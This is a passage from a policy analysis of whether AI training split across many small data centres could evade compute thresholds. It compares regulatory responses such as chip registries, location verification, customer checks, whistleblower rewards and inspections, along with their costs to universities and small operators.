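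Control over supply also lets a government limit how fast a fleet can grow, but it is less useful for finding chips that someone has already bought. Ansari notes that export controls alone don't let officials confirm who is using a chip after its sale or detect shipments through third countries. They also don't stop a restricted buyer from renting the same compute.

The 35,000 H100s in a ten-site fleet make up less than 0.2% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total, so they want governments to locate existing chips as well as track new ones.

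### How serious is the problem?

The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that thresholds were always a temporary solution. As compute becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If a government raises the threshold, developers learn to get the same capabilities with less compute and fall below it. A model can also improve by spending longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

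Ball then considers decentralised training, meaning any training across several data centres. Governments don't want to make cloud companies check every customer's identity, so they propose checks only for customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Ball thinks that if this limit is published, anyone who wants to avoid the checks will know how small to keep each part of a training run.

This is a good argument against limits that apply separately to each facility or provider. It is weaker against the EU, California and New York laws, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the total they count. A developer who splits a run and fails to report it is breaking the law, though the violation may be harder to catch. Ball's point about efficiency is a stronger objection to these laws. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so those models would be below the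 two American thresholds wherever they were trained.

In 2024, Ball didn't know whether a developer could combine different owners' data centres or different kinds of chips, or how close together the sites would have to be. Experiments by Palanciyan and colleagues and by Core Automation have since answered much of this. But neither used nearly as much compute as training a frontier model takes, so his doubts about scale are unresolved.

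Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives reasons for less concern. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even when each company's sites are counted together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers about their largest customers. Anyone else would need a great deal of money, scarce chips and large fibre cables between their sites, and laying the cables would be easy to notice.

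The point about ownership has held up fairly well, since five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. But the other 29% was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 160 fleets of 35,000 H100s. Transformer also expected future models to need about ten times more training compute, which would have kept small owners out, but Anthropic's figure makes that less certain.

The argument about fibre now looks weaker. It applies to the very fast networks the largest companies are building between campuses, but Google's test across the United States used much slower connections, which an operator can rent. Such links are still untested for training a frontier model. *Transformer* itself warned that reinforcement learning might remove the need for large sites and special cables, though Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told it this was highly uncertain.

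In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman models training above current thresholds on sites too small to require registration, and finds that it is feasible but uneconomic today because it costs more.

By the earlier estimates, training on ten H100 sites costs about $95 million more than doing the same useful work in one cluster. How many developers would pay that to avoid a rule depends on what the rule does. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, and the penalty for a large developer's first violation is at most $1 million. Hardly anyone would pay an extra $95 million to avoid that. Under an international ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose, developers would have no legal way to train a frontier model, so a determined one would have much more reason to pay. Compute structuring is therefore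 a minor worry for today's reporting laws but a serious one for any agreement that bans large training runs.

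## What could regulators watch instead of large clusters?

Regulators could watch the chips, the companies that own them and the customers who rent them, whatever the size of the data centre. Much of this needs only sales records, loan files, inspections and employees willing to talk. But few of these measures apply to AI training yet, and the American bill that comes closest to a tracking system targets chips sent abroad. Nearly all of the measures also work better on chips not yet sold than on the millions already in use.

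The table compares the main options as of 9 December 2026.

| Measure | What it shows | Use against a scattered run | Burden on small lawful operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | High for new chips | Low | Proposed |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Moderate | Low | In a US bill, for exported chips |
| Lower cluster limits | Smaller sites | Moderate | High | Proposed |
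| Memory limit | Sites able to hold a large model | High only if the limit is low | High | Proposed |
| Limits on links between chips | Nothing; it restricts use | Low | Moderate | Not yet possible inside chips |
| Adding up sites under common control | One company's total compute | High if ownership is clear | Low | Not applied to compute |
| Shared customer checks | One customer's total rentals | High for rented chips | Moderate for small cloud firms | Not in force |
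| Duties on companies | A developer's spending and safety practices | High for known developers | Depends on the cut-off | Partly in force |
| Whistleblower rewards | What insiders know | Moderate | Very low | Passed by the US Senate, for export violations |
| Financial records | Purchases, loans and leases | Moderate | Very low | Usable in investigations now |
| Inspections | What is at a known site | High but slow | Moderate | Possible now |

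### Following chips from factory to owner

A chip registry would give every advanced AI chip an identity number and record each owner. The manufacturer would enter the first sale, and later sellers would enter each resale. A regulator could then count the chips a company owns, whether they are in one building or fifty.

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware-level measures and thinks a registry needs some engineering but no fundamental research. It helps that chip manufacturing is concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres.

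Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports a proposal close to a registry. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would be a small step toward a registry. It would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips to give the department information on request, even if they don't need an export licence. The Congressional Budget Office expects the companies to have this information already and puts their combined cost at less than $214 million a year (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). For a firm with one small site, a registry would probably mean filling in a form whenever it bought or sold chips.

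But a registry would have to be very accurate. If it accounted for 99% of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 1% would be 200,000, enough for more than five fleets of 35,000 H100s. The registry would also list only owners, so a regulator would need other records to learn who was renting the chips and what for.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a regulator check some of the registry's entries. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines it as a secure way to confirm that a chip's reported location is genuine. In the most developed version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance:

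maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Location verification can show that a chip sold to a European company has not ended up in China. It can't identify the building, or show whether chips at ten sites are training the same model. For a fleet of small data centres, regulators would mainly use it to check what the owner had declared.

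The Chip Security Act could make some form of location check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains language from the act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote on the bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill has a good chance of becoming law, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

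The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits". The department could so choose inspections or signed statements instead of tracking signals.

That version also applies only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. If the final law keeps this wording, it won't cover EPRI's planned sites or any other fleet in the United States.

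The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

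Nvidia has, however, built an optional software update that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). This makes Foster's account more plausible, though software for willing customers is easier to build than a system that has to withstand tampering. Ansari rates software methods as near-term and says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

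Critics also fear that tracking would let someone switch chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites a clause that bars interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch. By contrast, Barnett wants new chips to work only if they can prove their location. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would come closer to Barnett's proposal. It would create a licence for operating advanced chips, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

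### Lowering the limits

A government could keep its register of clusters and require smaller ones to register too. Barnett lists this as one possible response to distributed training, but warns that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

The table below roughly shows the trade-off. The second column is the number of sites that would have to register if all the compute not held by the five largest owners, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, were in sites exactly at the limit. The real number would be lower because many of those chips are in larger clusters. The third column is the number of H100s a developer would need to perform 10^26 useful FLOP in 90 days if every site stayed just under the limit, assuming the same 35% utilisation and formula for lost efficiency as the earlier estimates.

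| Limit per site | Sites to register, at most | H100s needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one cluster) | – | 37,000 |
| 3,500 H100s | 1,700 | 78,000 |
| 1,000 H100s | 5,800 | 116,000 |
| 100 H100s | 58,000 | 242,000 |
| 16 H100s | 363,000 | 434,000 |

Lowering the limit from 3,500 chips to 16 means the run needs five to six times as many chips, but it multiplies the possible number of registered sites by more than 200. The efficiency formula comes from runs with at most eight copies of a model, so the last two rows are little more than guesses. Still, the regulator's workload clearly grows much faster than the developer's costs.

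Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough, citing Rahman's work on distributed training. To train a trillion-parameter model with DiLoCo, each site needs 12 to 20 terabytes of memory, the amount in 150 to 250 H100s. With less memory, a site would have to train a smaller model or exchange far more data with other sites.

A memory limit would have to be about that low to make a difference, since a 5-megawatt site has around 280 terabytes. Unmonitored sites could still run even the leading open models, which take up only about a terabyte. But many university clusters would exceed the limit, and the effect on them would depend on what registration required. Filling in an annual form would be a nuisance, but having to move their chips into a monitored data centre could end a research programme.

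Another proposal would limit the speed of the links between chips. Ansari describes a version that caps links outside an approved group of chips at just under 1 gigabyte per second. That is about 8 gigabits per second, more than the 2 to 5 that Google's connections carried when it trained a model across the United States. The limit would mostly affect ordinary clusters, including those used for scientific computing, and would give developers another reason to adopt methods that need little communication.

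Ansari rates such limits as speculative when they are built into chips, and nobody makes chips with them yet. Limiting cluster size through infrastructure outside the chips is closer to practical. But Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without also preventing legitimate work. Ansari also cites a warning that progress in distributed training makes the long-term value of these limits "increasingly questionable".

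### Adding up sites and companies

A limit can also apply to everything one company controls. PJM tried this for electricity demand, though only for sites within a mile of each other. California and New York already count affiliates' revenue when deciding who is a large developer. A similar rule for compute would count all the chips a company and its affiliates own or rent.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would instead count chips as one cluster when they work on the same task. To apply that definition, a regulator has to find out what the chips are doing. It is easier to check who owns or rents them, because that is on paper. But a rule based on ownership and rental would also count a company with 25 sites answering chatbot requests as a large operator, and the company would have to explain what it uses the sites for. A firm with one small site would not have to do anything.

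Joint projects such as EPRI's, which has four partners, would need clearer rules. The most sensible test is probably who decides what the chips run, since that person or company could assign them all to one model.

Governments could also regulate developers as companies, without waiting for a model to pass a threshold. The California and New York laws do this in part, but revenue matters only once a company has trained, or plans to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A law could instead cover any company that spends more than $100 million a year on compute for AI training and research. This would include a developer that rented ten H100 sites for three months, at about $223 million, and leave out nearly all universities. It would also include Anthropic, whose models mostly fell below 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

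As algorithms improve, a spending test would stay useful for longer than a FLOP threshold, because a leading company is likely to spend any savings on more research. It would still depend on companies keeping honest accounts, and it would be of little use against a secret government project. Barnett suggests that developers should at least have to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware. Stricter options include outside audits and permanent on-site inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.

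### Comparing notes on customers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with every cloud provider it uses. Banks have to check who their customers are and who owns them, and Ansari describes similar checks for anyone renting large amounts of compute. Each provider could do this fairly easily by itself, but combining what they find is difficult.

In one proposal Ansari describes, providers would track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and send a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Suppose a customer rents 7,000 H100s from each of five providers, and the warning comes at a quarter of 10^26 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the customer would reach that level after about 118 days if each provider counted separately, but after 24 days if the providers combined their records.

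Providers may not want competitors to know who their customers are, so a regulator or another neutral body would have to add up each customer's chip-hours across providers. It would need only the customer's identity and the number of chip-hours from each provider. Small cloud companies would have to pay someone to do the checks, though many already collect similar information for their lenders.

The revoked executive order of 2023 included identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The new defence bill may bring back some of these checks. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A provider couldn't follow such a rule without knowing who its customers were. These measures wouldn't reveal a fleet whose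 operator owns the chips.

### Why more sites can mean more evidence

Each small site is harder to notice than a campus, but a fleet of them produces more paperwork and involves more people. Ten sites usually need ten leases, ten power contracts and ten fibre connections. If each of EPRI's 25 sites kept one guard and one technician on duty at all hours, the fleet would employ about 210 people in those two jobs alone. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance of at least one report would be 88%, compared with 9% for a single site with nine employees.

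This is more useful for finding sites than for learning what they do. A guard may not know what the chips are training. The engineers in charge of the run know, but a run on 25 sites may not need many more engineers than a run on one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways for countries to check each other's large-scale use of AI chips, which they call layers:

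- Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps could intercept data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure things like power use, to check that declared work accounts for all of it.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage employees to report violations.
- Interviews with employees could expose inconsistent accounts.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations from outside.

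Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They consider the last three the most readily available because they need little or no new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Countries would also have to rule out hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". This is the hardest part for a fleet of small data centres, because inspectors can't attach a tap or a sensor to a site they haven't found. Some technical research doesn't address this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes a way to produce evidence of what a known cluster has been doing, but excludes undeclared compute.

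Rewards could encourage more insiders to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Under the version introduced in 2025, an informant could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Bill Would Reward Those Who Report Illegal Exports of AI Chips* (2025).

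The model for a chip whistleblower programme is one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial regulator. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues that copying it would help America enforce its export controls. IAPS's *Issue Brief* reports that the SEC programme helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, and predicts that the chip version will pay for itself. However, the researchers who proposed the notification requirement say that slow reviews have weakened other reward programmes.

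The act wouldn't cover someone who reports an undeclared training run that breaks no export rule. California protects such employees from retaliation but doesn't offer a similar reward. Even if it did, the state's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would cap the reward at $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be enough for an engineer to risk a well-paid career.

Financial records would help investigators connect the sites. For example, the customer contracts that neoclouds show their lenders may link the hardware, the building and the developer. Ansari also describes using customs data to spot unusual flows of chips between countries, which is already possible. These records are less useful when a fleet's owner pays from its own funds, or when smugglers supplied the chips.

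Inspections are the most direct check once a regulator has a list of sites. Ansari rates them as possible now but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Visiting each of EPRI's 25 sites four times a year would take 100 visits. A regulator that registered hundreds of thousands of tiny clusters could inspect only a small sample. An inspection might take up a day of a technician's time at a small site and cause the operator some worry about trade secrets.

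### The chips already in use

Chips that manufacturers have already sold are the hardest to account for. Barnett considers new production much easier to track because so few factories make the chips. Older chips may have changed hands several times, and smuggled ones may have no formal records. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 restricted chips into China in a single year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. The 100,000 figure would be almost three times the number of chips in a ten-site H100 fleet.

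Regulators could start a chip registry with manufacturers' sales records, then ask each buyer what happened to the chips. Honest owners would mostly be able to answer. The H100 also has security features that could support location checks without new hardware, but owners would have to install software for the checks.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full set of controls built into their chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. If the companies started now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Until then, owners would still have plenty of older chips without the controls.

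### Could governments leave it too late?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that spreading hardware could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all later agreed they should. His plan to move clusters into monitored data centres becomes unworkable if enough chips are in places nobody can find. He thinks widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Like Scher and colleagues, he worries about the absolute number of untracked chips, which can grow even while most of the world's compute stays in large data centres.

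Better algorithms could quickly make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, and the highest is sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year, or 16 days on one 5-megawatt site with H100s. A register of hardware would then soon stop being useful.

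Ansari describes a related timing problem. Most of the measures that are ready now help with monitoring and administrative rules. A treaty between rivals would need stronger tools, such as chips that count their own operations, but these are the least developed. By the time they are ready, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough to make them practical.

Barnett admits that nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much access to compute is worth giving up. He also says his measures are less useful to governments that accept less assurance, such as those relying on safety reports and legal liability. Europe, California and New York are closer to that position, so they could reasonably begin with registries and company reports and leave stricter controls for later.

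### What oversight would cost everyone else

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that governing compute means governing all computing. This is a strong objection to very low limits. A rule covering every group of 16 H100s would include university laboratories, hospitals and perhaps the cabinets that Span wants to put beside houses, which would put home addresses on the register. As chips improve, the same limit would cover increasingly ordinary machines.

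Mueller's objection is weaker for rules that start at thousands of specialised chips. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A single 5-megawatt site could fall within that scope, but a laboratory with a few hundred chips would not. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a draft of the Chip Security Act likewise left out consumer hardware. Scattered training makes the objection more pressing because it gives regulators a reason to lower their thresholds.

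Any fixed compliance cost also takes a larger share of the budget at universities and small firms. If compliance takes one full-time employee at $120,000 a year, that is about 0.1% of the annual rent a 5-megawatt H100 site would earn, but it could pay for one or two doctoral students at a university. Rules based on spending or on total chips under common control would exempt most of these organisations.

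Some measures raise privacy concerns for people who own no AI chips. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of distributed training, though he doubts this would work against competent adversaries. It could also mean monitoring many customers who have nothing to do with AI training. Baker and colleagues recommend technologies that check compliance without revealing models, data or code, and warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power.

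Small sites may also be worth having because they spread control of AI compute more widely. Five companies already own 71% of it worldwide. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in fewer, larger data centres. Small buyers could still use the chips, but they would depend on companies that can raise prices or refuse service, and some of those companies compete with them.

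It is uncertain how much small owners could balance the largest developers. They are unlikely to train the best models, given the costs of scattered training and the research needed beforehand. But they can run open models, which gives hospitals, universities and smaller countries an alternative to buying from a few suppliers. A registry would let them keep their chips and only require them to report where the chips are. Barnett's limits on sales would take away much of that independence, so a government would need strong evidence of danger to justify them.
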